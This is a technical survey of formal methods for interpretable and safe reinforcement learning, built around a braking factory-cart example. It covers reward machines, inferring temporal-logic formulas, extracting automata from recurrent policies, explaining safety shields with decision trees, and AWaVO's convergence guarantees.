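The automaton's state records progress that the cart's position does not show. Halfway along the track, the cart should head for the bay if the automaton is in q₀ and for the station if it is in q₁. A reward for the whole task therefore depends on history, which breaks the Markov property. The standard remedy is to train the agent in a product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, q) of a cart state and an automaton state. Manganaris and colleagues describe the added q as the minimal memory the agent needs.

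A reward machine is an automaton that also gives a reward on each arrow. For the cart, it might give 1 for reaching the bay, 1 for then reaching the station, and −10 for a collision. If designers rewarded the cart just for being at the bay, it could collect more reward by driving in and out forever, but the machine gives that reward only once. Because the cart's motion does not depend on the automaton's state q, training can also reuse each recorded move by working out the reward it would have received at every stage of the task.

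The reward machine can still misrepresent the formula, because the formula forbids collisions, while the reward of −10 only penalises them. Rewards are even harder to design for tasks that never end. For the office robot that must keep visiting two offices, a run succeeds if the automaton returns to an accepting state infinitely often, a rule called Büchi acceptance. According to Manganaris and colleagues, researchers first built rewards for such tasks from automata with a more complicated rule, called Rabin acceptance. Later work proved that for some tasks no reward based on Rabin acceptance leads to the best policy. Researchers then turned to a restricted kind of Büchi automaton.

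An operator who can see q knows which stage the cart has reached, and so why it is driving towards the station rather than the bay, but not why the network output a particular speed. The network's action might also not depend on q. An engineer can test this by changing q while keeping the other inputs fixed and checking whether the action changes.

### Training robots to make and serve a hot dog

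*A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* (Li, Serlin and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known demonstration of this approach on real robots. One robot arm had to turn on a grill, cook a sausage, put it in a bun, add ketchup and turn off the grill, in that order. A second robot had to wait until it detected both a hot dog and a customer, then serve the hot dog. The researchers wrote these tasks in a version of LTL for finite runs that has robustness scores. The automaton for cooking had 22 states and 43 arrows, and the one for serving 8 states and 22 arrows.

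At each step, the reward is the robustness of whichever guard is closest to letting the task advance. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must visit region A or B, then C, and always avoid D. Suppose each region has a radius of 1, and the robot is 4 from the centre of A, 6 from the centre of B and 3 from the centre of D. The guard out of the first state is "A and not D, or B and not D", and its robustness is

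max(min(1 − 4, 3 − 1), min(1 − 6, 3 − 1)) = max(−3, −5) = −3.

Moving towards A raises the score, so the robot gets useful feedback long before it reaches A. When the next arrow depended only on something outside the robot's control, such as a customer's arrival, the researchers rewarded the robot for staying still.

They used the guards on arrows into trap states as safety constraints. A control barrier function, a technique from control theory, changed the network's action by the smallest amount needed to satisfy these constraints. The robots violated no constraint during training with this correction, but learned to avoid unsafe regions only gradually without it.

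The networks trained in simulation for six hours on cooking and three on serving, then controlled the real robots. Li and colleagues tested each policy in 30 trials with the plates and the ketchup in random positions. The barrier function and a list of general facts each noticeably raised the success rate. The facts, such as that a gripper cannot be both open and closed, removed impossible arrows from the automaton. They helped more with serving, where the automaton has more branches. Two imitation-learning methods trained on 200 demonstrations failed at the cooking task, partly because their movements were not precise enough.

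The automaton also helped the researchers find where a policy was weak. They started the robot in each automaton state 30 times and measured how often and how quickly it moved on. Reaching a given position was the easiest skill to learn. Progress on the grill switch was slow because the reward came only when the switch flipped, and applying ketchup took the most steps. A single success rate for the whole task would not have located these problems. The researchers could find them without inspecting the networks, which had four hidden layers of up to 400 neurons.

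But the formula describes only the task the designers set. A policy that failed all 30 trials would have had the same formula as one that passed them. Li and colleagues did not formally verify the learned policies. Their safety constraints apply to the path of the robot's hand, which they model with simple linear motion, so the guarantee does not rule out the arm's elbow hitting the grill.

### How automata grow

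An automaton for a cart that must run ten errands in a fixed order needs 11 states, one for each number of errands completed, from zero to ten. If the cart may run them in any order, the automaton has to record which errands are complete, and it needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states. In the worst case, the size of a deterministic automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formula.

Li and colleagues suggest keeping several small automata, one for each part of the task. Ten automata with two states each can replace the one with 1,024. The agent still faces the same number of combinations, but a person can read each automaton. This option isn't available for STL because, as Li and colleagues note, STL has no automaton counterpart. They also note that its robustness score depends on the whole run, so the agent gets a reward only at the end. Manganaris and colleagues describe one workaround,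 storing the last n states as part of the current one, which works if n steps are enough to evaluate the formula.

### Inferring a formula from recorded runs

If nobody wrote down the task, or if the policy may have learned something else, an algorithm can look for a formula that fits what the policy does. Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, present a method called TLNet. It looks for formulas of the form "eventually (task) and always (constraint)" in four steps:

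1. Collect runs of the policy and other runs to compare them with. The user also supplies a list of possible propositions, such as v ≤ 0.
2. Discard any proposition that holds always, sometimes or never in similar proportions of the two sets.
3. Give each remaining proposition a weight in each part of the formula. Adjust the weights by gradient descent until the policy's runs have positive robustness and the other runs have negative robustness.
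4. Remove the smallest weights, train again, and repeat until the formula is short.

Suppose the trained cart is compared with one that never brakes. The proposition "the battery is not empty" holds throughout both sets, so the filter removes it. Only the trained cart stops; the other always hits the obstacle. TLNet might therefore return F (v ≤ 0) ∧ G (d ≥ 1).

We can also compare the same policy with a cart that brakes at every step. Both carts usually stop without a collision, so the filter would probably remove both propositions. The carts differ in how close they get, so the resulting formula might be F (d ≤ 2). Each formula describes a difference between two sets of runs, and neither by itself is the policy's goal.

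In three simulated robot environments, TLNet produced shorter formulas than earlier methods did, with fewer "or" clauses and less variation between training runs, and it classified the robots' runs at least as accurately. Consistency across training runs is reassuring, but it does not show that a formula is the right one, because different formulas can have similar error rates on the same data, as Fronda and Abbas (2022) observed in *Differentiable Inference of Temporal Logic Formulas*.

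Two other methods avoid the comparison set. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) uses only the policy's own runs and looks for a formula of limited length that accepts all of them and as little else as possible. Without the second condition, a formula that is true of everything would fit perfectly. Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use the policy itself. For each candidate formula, they train a new policy to satisfy it and compare its action preferences with those of the original. The search moves to a similar formula if that formula's policy matches better, and stops when none does. This method comes closer to identifying a goal because it looks for a task that would have produced such a policy. However, it requires training a policy for every candidate, and the search can stop at a formula that is better than similar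 ones but not the best overall.

### A formula that fits every recorded run

Suppose an engineer records 50 runs of the original cart, all starting from seven cells at speed 2. The probability of a collision is 0.0199 per run, so the chance that none of the 50 collides is 0.9801⁵⁰, or about 37%. If none does, G (d ≥ 1) fits every recorded run. The formula is still false of the policy, because the cart can hit the obstacle in the next run if the brake fails at five cells and again at three.

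More runs from the same start would probably have exposed this error, but they can't expose every error. At speed 2, a cart that starts seven cells away can be at seven, five, three or one, but never at four. The formula G ¬(d = 4 ∧ v = 2) therefore fits every such run, and a search for the tightest formula may well include it. A cart that starts eight cells away violates it after two steps. An engineer who believed the formula would ignore the state where the cart's first attempt to brake matters most.

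Both formulas are precise enough to check. Given a model of the brake, a model checker would find the 2% of runs that violate G (d ≥ 1). It would also find the run from eight cells if the engineer included that starting point. Being checkable is an advantage over a free-form explanation from a language model, as Yuasa and colleagues point out in presenting TLNet. But inferred formulas are usually tested by classification accuracy, which measures only how well they fit a sample of runs. Until someone checks a formula against the policy, it describes a regularity in observed behaviour.

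### Extracting an automaton from a network with memory

Suppose the cart that collects parts has a recurrent policy and does not receive q as an input. It has to remember for itself whether it has visited the bay, and it does so in its hidden state, a list of real numbers that it updates at every step. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) introduced a way to turn such a memory into a finite automaton:

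1. Train a small network that compresses the hidden state into B numbers, rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, and reconstructs the original from them. Train another one for the observations.
2. Insert both into the policy, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through the rounding. As *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) explains, further training to imitate the original policy can recover lost performance.
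3. Run the policy and record each rounded memory, the action that goes with it, and the memory that follows each observation. The result is a Moore machine, an automaton with an action attached to each state.
4. Merge states that lead to the same actions whatever the cart observes next.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the rounding allows up to 3ᴮ memory states. For B = 10 this is 59,049, though a policy may reach only a few of them. In the video game Pong, merging reduced the extracted machine from 380 memory states to 4, and it still achieved the perfect score of 21.

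For the cart, the machine might have three states: "drive towards the bay", "drive towards the station" and "stop". It would look much like an automaton the designers could have written, but it would be evidence about the network. If the machine used the same state for both trips, the engineer would suspect that the policy kept no memory of the cart's visit to the bay. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* reports that such machines can reveal when a policy makes no significant use of memory.

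Unless the state machine replaces the network, it is a surrogate with the same risks as an extracted tree, even if the machine and the network score the same. It may also have no transition for an observation that never occurred during recording. Its four states have no names, so someone has to watch the game to work out what each one represents, and merging may have combined situations that a person would keep separate.

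A finite memory makes model checking possible. With 4 memory states and the 18 combinations of distance and speed within six cells, a cart would have at most 72 combined states, not counting the collision. A model checker could compute the cart's risk exactly, and the result would hold for the cart if the machine controlled it.

### Choosing the propositions

All these methods depend on propositions that a person chose. If "the floor is wet" is not on the list, no inferred formula can include it, however much it affects the cart. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022) builds its formulas from yes-or-no features of each situation. To apply it to the strategy game StarCraft II, the researchers first had to write a program that extracts these features from recorded games. The method also groups runs with similar patterns of action before looking for formulas,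 so that one formula does not have to cover several strategies.

A proposition can also be true but useless. The original cart cannot reverse, so "the distance never increases" holds under any policy. *Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge* (Xu, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) scores a formula by how much it adds to what the user already knows, so a formula that prior knowledge makes certain adds nothing. That knowledge is difficult to write down as probabilities, and the probabilities will differ between a machine operator and the engineer who built the cart.

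When people write the formula, the robot needs a way to detect whether each proposition is true. Li and colleagues used a camera and an object detector to recognise a finished hot dog. If the detector misclassified an empty plate as a finished hot dog, the automaton could advance and the robot would serve the empty plate. The displayed stage would then be wrong even though the formula and the automaton were correct. Manganaris and colleagues describe methods that treat each label as a probability instead of assuming that labels are perfect.

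### Work since 2025

Recent inference methods address some of the weaknesses in the cart example. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) presents a method for learning probabilistic formulas that separate desirable from undesirable strategies. For the cart, such a formula could state that the probability of never colliding from seven cells is at least 0.98, which is true of the policy, whereas "it never collides" is false. The method in *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) infers an STL formula from an expert's demonstrations and trains a policy to satisfy it, so people can read the task the agent has learned. That task can still be the wrong one if the demonstrations share an accidental regularity, as the cart's runs from seven cells did.

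Manganaris and colleagues report a shift in training towards policies that can carry out many tasks. Some take a sequence of subgoals from the automaton as input and others take a numerical summary of the entire formula, so they can attempt tasks they were not trained on. However, the formula then acts as a prompt, with no guarantee that the policy will satisfy it. Many of these methods also assume that every proposition means reaching a place, which suits navigation better than requirements about speed or force.

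Manganaris and colleagues find that researchers have tested most policies learned from inferred specifications only in very simple environments, though the latest studies cover two-dimensional robot navigation, simulated walking robots and autonomous driving.

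## Explaining why a safety shield blocks an action

Designers can also restrict a policy while it runs by adding a shield, a component that checks each action against a specification and a model and blocks those that make a violation too likely. If the cart is four cells from the obstacle at speed 2 and its network picks "keep", a shield can make the cart brake instead. The network remains opaque, but an operator can inspect the calculation that led the shield to block "keep".

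### How to compute a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. It combines a safety specification with a simplified model of the environment and treats the result as a game, which the controller loses if the system ever violates the specification. An algorithm finds all the states from which the controller can avoid losing, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that keep the system in those states. This requires planning ahead; for example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

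The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the action the agent chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. Neither arrangement requires access to the network's internals.

This kind of shield can't help a moving cart, because the brake might always fail several times in a row. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore calculate how likely a violation is. The risk of an action a in a state s is the probability of a violation if the system takes a now and the safest available action at every later step:

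risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × min risk(s′, a′), where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the minimum over the actions a′ available there.

A state that already violates the specification has risk 1. A model checker computes the risk for every state and action, either over an unlimited number of steps or over a fixed number. The model can leave out anything that affects only the reward, such as the cart's list of deliveries. In Jansen and colleagues' experiments, this made the models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller.

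### The cart's shield

Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set one limit on risk and use it to sort states into four categories:

- In a safe state, every action is within the limit.
- In a critical state, some actions are within the limit and others exceed it.
- In a dangerous state, every action exceeds the limit, but no violation has happened yet.
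- In an unsafe state, the system has already violated the specification.

Their shield permits every action within the limit. In a dangerous state, it permits only the action with the lowest risk.

Suppose the factory sets the limit at 0.05. Braking is a moving cart's safest action. At speed 1, a cart that brakes at every step hits the obstacle only if the brake fails once for each remaining cell, so its risk of collision from distance d is 0.1ᵈ. The table gives the risks at speed 2.

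| Distance d | Risk of "brake" | Risk of "keep" | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.020 = 0.002 | 0.020 | safe |
| 5 | 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.109 = 0.011 | 0.109 | critical |
| 4 | 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.020 | 0.19 | critical |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109 | 1 | dangerous |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 | 1 | dangerous |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | dangerous |

In each sum, the first term covers a brake that works and the second covers a brake that fails. A cart that keeps its speed moves two cells and then brakes, so the risk of "keep" equals the risk of "brake" two cells closer. At speed 1, the cart is safe at three cells or more, critical at two and dangerous at one. A stopped cart is safe.

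At one cell and speed 2, the shield permits both actions because both have risk 1. Braking might soften the impact, but the specification treats all collisions alike.

Jansen and colleagues use a relative rule instead of a fixed limit. Their shield permits an action if its risk, multiplied by a number δ between 0 and 1, is no higher than the risk of the safest action. This always leaves at least one action available, but it works badly for the cart because "keep" is nine to ten times as risky as "brake" at every distance from three to six cells. With δ = 0.1, the shield permits "keep" even at three cells, and with δ = 0.2 it blocks "keep" even at six.

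### Why a list of permitted actions explains little

A shield is usually a lookup table that lists the permitted actions for each state. An operator who looked up four cells and speed 2 would find "brake", but the entry would not show what could go wrong if the cart kept its speed. The table can also be enormous. The largest Rieder and colleagues built has 232,216 entries.

Turning the table into a decision tree helps, but the tree tends to be larger than one for a policy, because a shield permits a set of actions in each state while a policy picks only one. Five actions give 31 possible non-empty sets, and the tree has to separate any two states with different sets. dtControl shrinks trees for controllers by choosing among the permitted actions, but it can't do this for a shield, because a tree that left out a permitted action would misdescribe the shield.

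### Three levels of explanation

Rieder and colleagues divide the explanation into three smaller trees, which answer increasingly specific questions. Level 1 is a decision tree that assigns every state to one of the four categories. Engineers can supply tests that combine several inputs, and with two such tests the cart's tree is short:

```
if d ≤ 0:          unsafe
else if d ≥ 3v:    safe
else if d ≥ 2v:    critical
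else:              dangerous
```

At four cells and speed 2, the state is critical because d is less than 3v but at least 2v. If each test could use only one input, the tree would need at least seven tests instead of three.

Level 2 has a separate tree for each critical or dangerous leaf of the Level 1 tree, showing which actions the shield permits there. The cart has only two actions, so the tree for its critical states is a single leaf, "brake". In Rieder and colleagues' own example, a vehicle is four metres from an object. The Level 1 tree classes any distance from three to ten metres as critical. The Level 2 tree shows that the shield permits only braking below five metres, but that above five metres it also permits the vehicle to keep its speed.

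Level 3 shows what could happen after a blocked action. An algorithm builds it in three steps:

1. Fix a policy that takes the blocked action in the current state and the safest action in every other state. This gives an induced Markov chain.
2. List the traces that end in a violation, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds the limit.
3. Merge traces that begin the same way into a tree.

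For "keep" at four cells and speed 2, the possible traces are these:

```
(4, 2): keep
    (2, 2): brake
        fails (0.1): collision               total 0.10
        works (0.9), (1, 1): brake
            fails (0.1): collision           total 0.09
            works (0.9): the cart stops      total 0.81
```

The most probable collision has probability 0.10, which exceeds the limit of 0.05, so the algorithm stops there. The operator would see a single branch, in which the cart keeps its speed, the brake fails at two cells and the cart crashes. This branch is enough to justify blocking "keep", but it shows only about half of the 0.19 risk. With a limit of 0.15, the tree would include both collisions.

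The Level 3 tree is a kind of probabilistic counterexample. *Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* (2016) defines the most indicative counterexample as one that uses the fewest paths and, among those, has the highest total probability. Listing the most probable paths first achieves this, but *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) notes that the most probable individual paths sometimes don't show the most likely kind of violation. Suppose after "keep" the brake could fail with probability 0.06, and the cart could skid into the obstacle in a hundred slightly different ways, each with probability 0.001. Skidding would be more likely overall, with a total probability of 0.1, but the tree would show only the brake failure.

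### Frozen lakes, highways and taxiways

Rieder and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid of slippery tiles without falling into holes, and each move has a 5% chance of taking it in a different direction. In one example, the Level 3 tree showed why the agent may not move north from one tile, using traces with a total probability of 0.08, which is above the risk limit of 0.075.

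The experiments used ten random lakes of each size, from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 tiles. The trees were up to several orders of magnitude smaller than the lookup tables, and learning a tree took about two seconds at every size. The trees stayed small when about 4% of the tiles were holes but grew when 20% were, because critical and dangerous tiles are harder to tell apart when several holes are close together. Agents trained with the shield learned to reach the goal, while agents trained without it stayed in the safe area near the start.

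In the highway task, a car must keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles, and the shield's risk limit is zero. The road has two or three lanes, and the car's speed is fixed or variable. In the taxiing task, an aircraft must stay near the centre line of a taxiway with a heading error of no more than 20 degrees. In one version the aircraft always turns as steered, and in the other it sometimes slips and turns too far. The table gives the size of each shield and the number of nodes in each tree.

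| Task | Lookup table entries | Single tree | Level 1 tree | Level 2 trees (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

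In the largest case, most of the reduction came from replacing the lookup table with a single tree, which has 555 nodes. Dividing the explanation into levels reduced this to 57 nodes plus a local tree averaging 45. (An appendix gives slightly different figures, just under 70 and 36.) In three of the six cases, the Level 1 tree and an average Level 2 tree together have more nodes than the single tree, so the levels help most when the shield is complicated. A local tree can also be larger than average, and one in the two-lane case with variable speed has 81 nodes.

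Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by tree size. They did not test whether people understood the trees, leaving a user study to future work. A small tree is probably easier to follow than a large one, but some of the complexity moves into its tests, which may be hard to understand. One highway test uses the distance that would remain before the car entered another vehicle's safety zone if it accelerated. This test counts as one node, although it combines the distance, both vehicles' speeds and the lane. The researchers found that another custom test would have made the largest Level 1 tree much smaller, but writing it would have required more knowledge of driving.

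### Permitted actions can add up to too much risk

A limit on each action does not always limit the risk of a whole run. If the factory lowered the cart's limit from 0.05 to 0.02, the shield would permit the same actions. At a distance of six cells, the cart could still keep its speed, because the risk of doing so is 0.0199. But that figure assumes that the cart brakes at every later step. The cart's usual policy also keeps its speed at a distance of three cells and speed 1, which the shield permits. Under that policy, the total probability of a collision is 0.028, which is above the 0.02 limit.

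*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the relative rule has the same weakness. It also proves that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a task for which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy alone.

The proof uses a small example. Suppose chance sends the cart left or right with equal probability, each side has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the factory allows a crash probability of 0.5. A policy that takes only one of the shortcuts is within the limit, but a policy that takes both always crashes. When the cart reaches the left shortcut, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. Blocking the shortcut may interfere with a safe policy, while permitting it on both sides lets the unsafe policy through.

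Heck and colleagues also construct shields that keep the total risk within the limit, but whether these shields permit an action can depend on what the agent did earlier, so the current state may not explain why an action was blocked. Rieder and colleagues' trees classify current states, so they could explain such a shield only if the state also recorded the relevant history. This problem does not arise when the limit is zero, as in the highway and taxiing tasks, because a shield can then guarantee safety and still permit every safe policy. This requires the system to start in a state from which it can avoid every violation.

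### Explaining safety with learned estimates

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, explain an agent's safety without model checking. They train two networks, called critics, on records of the agent's behaviour. One critic estimates the reward to expect after each action, and the other estimates the cost of future safety violations:

Q_risk(s, a) is the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, where c₀, c₁, c₂, … are the costs at successive steps.

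The critic's estimate assumes that the agent follows its own policy after the action, while a shield's risk assumes that the agent takes the safest actions. For the cart keeping its speed at six cells, a perfect critic with no discounting and a cost of 1 for a collision would give 0.028, compared with the shield's 0.020. The critic's figure is more useful for predicting what this cart will do, but it is an estimate with no guarantee.

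xSRL groups similar states and draws the policy as a graph, with the groups as nodes and the actions as arrows. It adds the two estimates to each node. If the agent has a separate safety policy that takes over when the estimated risk is high, the graph also labels each action as a task decision or a safety decision.

Shefin and colleagues tested xSRL on simulated navigation. Its graphs predicted an ordinary agent's actions 63% of the time, but only 32% to 43% of the time for agents under attack or with added safety measures. The errors in estimating risk ranged from 33% to 63% across the five agents, and only one was below the 33.5% limit claimed in the paper's introduction.

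The researchers also showed each of 270 people explanations based on the critics alone, the graph alone or both together (xSRL). They asked what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would succeed. For agents with safety measures, people answered 77.4% of the questions correctly with xSRL, 73.7% with the graph alone and 68.9% with the critics alone. With only 90 participants per method, chance could easily account for the difference between xSRL and the graph alone. The 73.7% average also doesn't match the results for individual agents, which average 64.5%. For agents under attack without safety measures, xSRL and the graph alone both scored 60.4%.

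When asked to pick the safer of two agents, an average of 81% of participants chose correctly with xSRL and 84% with the graph alone. They had also watched videos of the agent failing without a safety measure and succeeding with one. Because no group saw the videos without an explanation, the experiment can't show how much any of the explanations helped. It does provide some evidence that risk estimates are easier to use when people can also see the agent's overall behaviour.

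### What an explained shield leaves unexplained

A shield's explanation does not show why the agent chose one permitted action over another. At six cells and speed 2, the cart may brake or keep its speed, and all three levels are consistent with either choice. To learn why the network kept the cart at speed 2, an operator would need an explanation of the network.

The shield can also hide what the network has learned. Suppose the network picks "keep" in every state. The shield would make the cart brake everywhere that its original policy brakes, except at one cell and speed 2, where a crash is certain anyway. The cart would appear to drive carefully although its network had never learned to brake. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a related effect as an advantage, because an agent trained with a shield can learn its task without having to learn to avoid danger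 by trial and error. But engineers then can't assume that the agent would be safe without the shield. Logging every action the shield replaces would reveal whether the network depends on the shield.

The explanation also depends on the same model as the shield. On the wet floor, where the brake fails three times in ten, braking from six cells away at speed 2 would have a risk of 0.053. The state would be dangerous, but the tree would still classify it as safe because d is at least 3v. In the largest highway task that Rieder and colleagues tested, an inaccurate model led to a few crashes during training, even though the shield was supposed to permit no risk.

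A Level 3 tree can help expose such errors because it shows the probabilities behind a decision. An engineer who saw a failure rate of 0.1 beside the brake could compare it with the maintenance records. But the method builds these trees only for blocked actions. If the model wrongly made "keep" look safe, the shield would permit it, and engineers would have no tree to check.

Newer shields allow for uncertainty about the model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that learns a range of possible models from data and guarantees, with high confidence, that the agent is safe in the real environment. If an engineer knew only that the cart's brake failed between 5% and 15% of the time, a shield that assumed the worst case would permit the same actions as before, and the Level 1 tree would not change. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe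 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating the shield as new data arrive. The trees would need updating too, and after an accident an investigator would have to know which version of the shield had been running.

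## Probabilistic inference and proofs of convergence

Wang and colleagues presented the algorithm Adaptive Wasserstein Variational Optimization (AWaVO) at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. They want to guarantee that training converges on an optimal policy, to know how fast it does so, and to measure how much hidden factors such as wind influenced a decision. They use "formal methods" to mean theorems about training, proved on paper without a model checker or a network verifier. Such a theorem covers every policy the algorithm could produce, provided the task meets certain assumptions, whereas a shield or a verification query concerns one particular model or network.

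### Choosing actions by inference

AWaVO builds on an approach called control as inference. Most reinforcement learning searches for the actions that earn the most reward. Control as inference assumes that a run went well and works out which actions the agent probably took. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no variable O to each step, where O = 1 marks the step as optimal:

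p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)).

A reward of 0 gives a probability of 1, and a reward of −1 gives about 0.37. Rewards have to be zero or negative to keep the probability from exceeding 1, but one can always ensure this by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them.

A trajectory is the full list of states and actions in a run. Given that every step is optimal, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to

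(its probability under the environment's transitions) × exp(its total reward).

If every action has only one possible outcome, the trajectory with the highest reward is the most probable one. The policy is the probability of each action in a state, given that all the remaining steps are optimal.

Treating control as inference in a probabilistic model lets researchers apply existing inference tools to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that recovering an agent's rewards from its behaviour becomes another query to the same model. Two current algorithms, MPO and SAC, are based on this framework, according to *Reinforcement Learning*.

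The inference can be badly wrong when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the cart is four cells from the obstacle at speed 2 and will follow its usual policy after this step. A collision gives a reward of −10, braking now gives −1 for the delay, and nothing else affects the reward.

| Action | Probability of a collision | Expected reward | Probability that the whole run is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
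| brake | 0.028 | −1 − 0.28 = −1.28 | 0.37 × 0.972 = 0.36 |
| keep | 0.19 | −1.9 | 0.81 |

Braking has the higher expected reward, but the inference gives "keep" a probability of 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.36), or 0.69. Raising the penalty for a collision from 10 to 1,000 would make almost no difference, because exp(−10) is already close to zero. The inference is conditioned on the run going well, which amounts to assuming that the cart has some control over whether its brake works.

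Levine corrects this by holding the transition probabilities fixed and adjusting only the policy. This is a form of variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution by the closest one in a simpler family. The probability of each action is then proportional to the exponential of its expected reward, and the cart brakes with probability 0.65. Dividing all the rewards by a "temperature" of 0.1 raises this to 0.998, and as the temperature approaches zero, the policy approaches the ordinary optimal one. AWaVO also holds the transitions fixed. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) uses the same optimality variable to learn from demonstrations that respect constraints, but its derivation assumes deterministic transitions.

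Another objection concerns exploration. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, point out that an agent has to consider what it will learn from its actions as well as the reward they will bring. They show that the popular version of control as inference can perform poorly on very basic problems, and that a small modification fixes it. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) calls the resulting probabilities invalid and arbitrarily poor. AWaVO differs from the version these papers criticise, because it allows functions other than the exponential and includes uncertainty about the model's parameters. But the criticism matters more for explanation than for control, because an algorithm can find a good policy with inaccurate probabilities, while AWaVO offers the probabilities themselves as the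 explanation.

### Constraints and the update rule

A constrained MDP is an MDP with costs as well as rewards. The agent has to solve

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_g(π) ≤ b + τ_c,

where J_r is the expected total reward of the policy π, J_g its expected total cost, b a fixed limit, and τ_c a small tolerance. Both totals discount later steps, and there can be several costs, each with its own limit. For the cart, the reward could favour fast deliveries and each collision could cost 1. With no discounting, a limit of 0.03 and almost no tolerance, the usual policy would be acceptable from six cells, since its collision probability is 0.028. A policy that also kept its speed at four cells would not be.

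Many algorithms fold the costs into the reward, with weights that they adjust during training. Wang and colleagues say that these methods are sensitive to their settings. AWaVO instead alternates between two goals:

1. Estimate the expected total of each cost under the current policy.
2. If every cost is within its limit plus the tolerance, change the policy to raise the reward.
3. Otherwise, change the policy to lower a cost that is too high.

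*CRPO* (2020) had already introduced an algorithm that switches between reward and constraints in this way, with its own proof of convergence. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had also treated constrained learning as inference before AWaVO. It first computes the best distribution that respects the constraints and then moves the policy towards it. Wang and colleagues claim that their framework is new because it is also intrinsically interpretable.

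AWaVO has two networks: an actor that proposes actions, and a critic that estimates the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only the average. For the cart, such a critic could estimate a 2.8% chance of a crash, where an ordinary critic would estimate a slightly lower average reward. After each policy update, AWaVO runs the inference that produces the next action.

### Sliced distances

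For this inference, AWaVO must measure how far apart two probability distributions are. The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can be infinite when one distribution gives positive probability to outcomes that the other rules out. If one policy always stopped the cart two cells from the obstacle and another always stopped it three cells away, the divergence would be infinite, although the stopping points are only one cell apart.

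The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, as if each were a pile of earth. For the two stopping policies it is 1, because all the probability has to move one cell. If one policy stopped two cells away in 90% of runs and the other in 80%, and both otherwise stopped three cells away, the distance would be 0.1.

The Wasserstein distance is easy to compute along a line but requires much more computation in many dimensions. The sliced version projects both distributions onto a line, measures the distance between the projections, and averages the result over many directions. Later variants use curved slices to capture more complicated shapes. AWaVO's actor network also selects the slices.

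Wang and colleagues prove that the result behaves like a distance: it is never negative, it is symmetric, and it satisfies the triangle inequality. It is guaranteed to be positive for two different distributions only if the slicing loses no information. They use cubic polynomials for the slices because polynomials of odd degree meet this condition.

One step in the published proof assumes that if one distance is at most the sum of two others, the same holds for their squares and higher powers. This is false in general. For example, distances of 2, 1 and 1 satisfy the first condition, but their squares are 4, 1 and 1, and 4 is more than 2. The conclusion is still true, and a standard inequality repairs the argument, but a machine proof checker would have rejected the step.

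### What the convergence theorems guarantee

According to the first of AWaVO's two convergence theorems, the policy's value rises towards that of an optimal policy as training continues. The theorem requires the reward to increase with the probability that a trajectory is optimal, and each cost to decrease with the probability that the trajectory satisfies the constraint. Levine's exponential rule is a special case in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability of optimality. Wang and colleagues present the condition as an interpretation of reward design, which usually depends on trial and error. The condition excludes inconsistent rewards, but it doesn't help the cart's designer decide how many seconds of delay to accept to avoid one collision.

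The second theorem gives the rate. After T policy updates, the gap between AWaVO and the optimal policy is of order 1/√T, with high probability. Four times as many updates halve the bound, and a hundred times as many reduce it to a tenth. The main assumptions are these:

- The true values of actions belong to a broad class of functions that infinitely wide networks can represent.
- The states and actions that the agent visits are spread out enough that no narrow range of inputs has too much probability.
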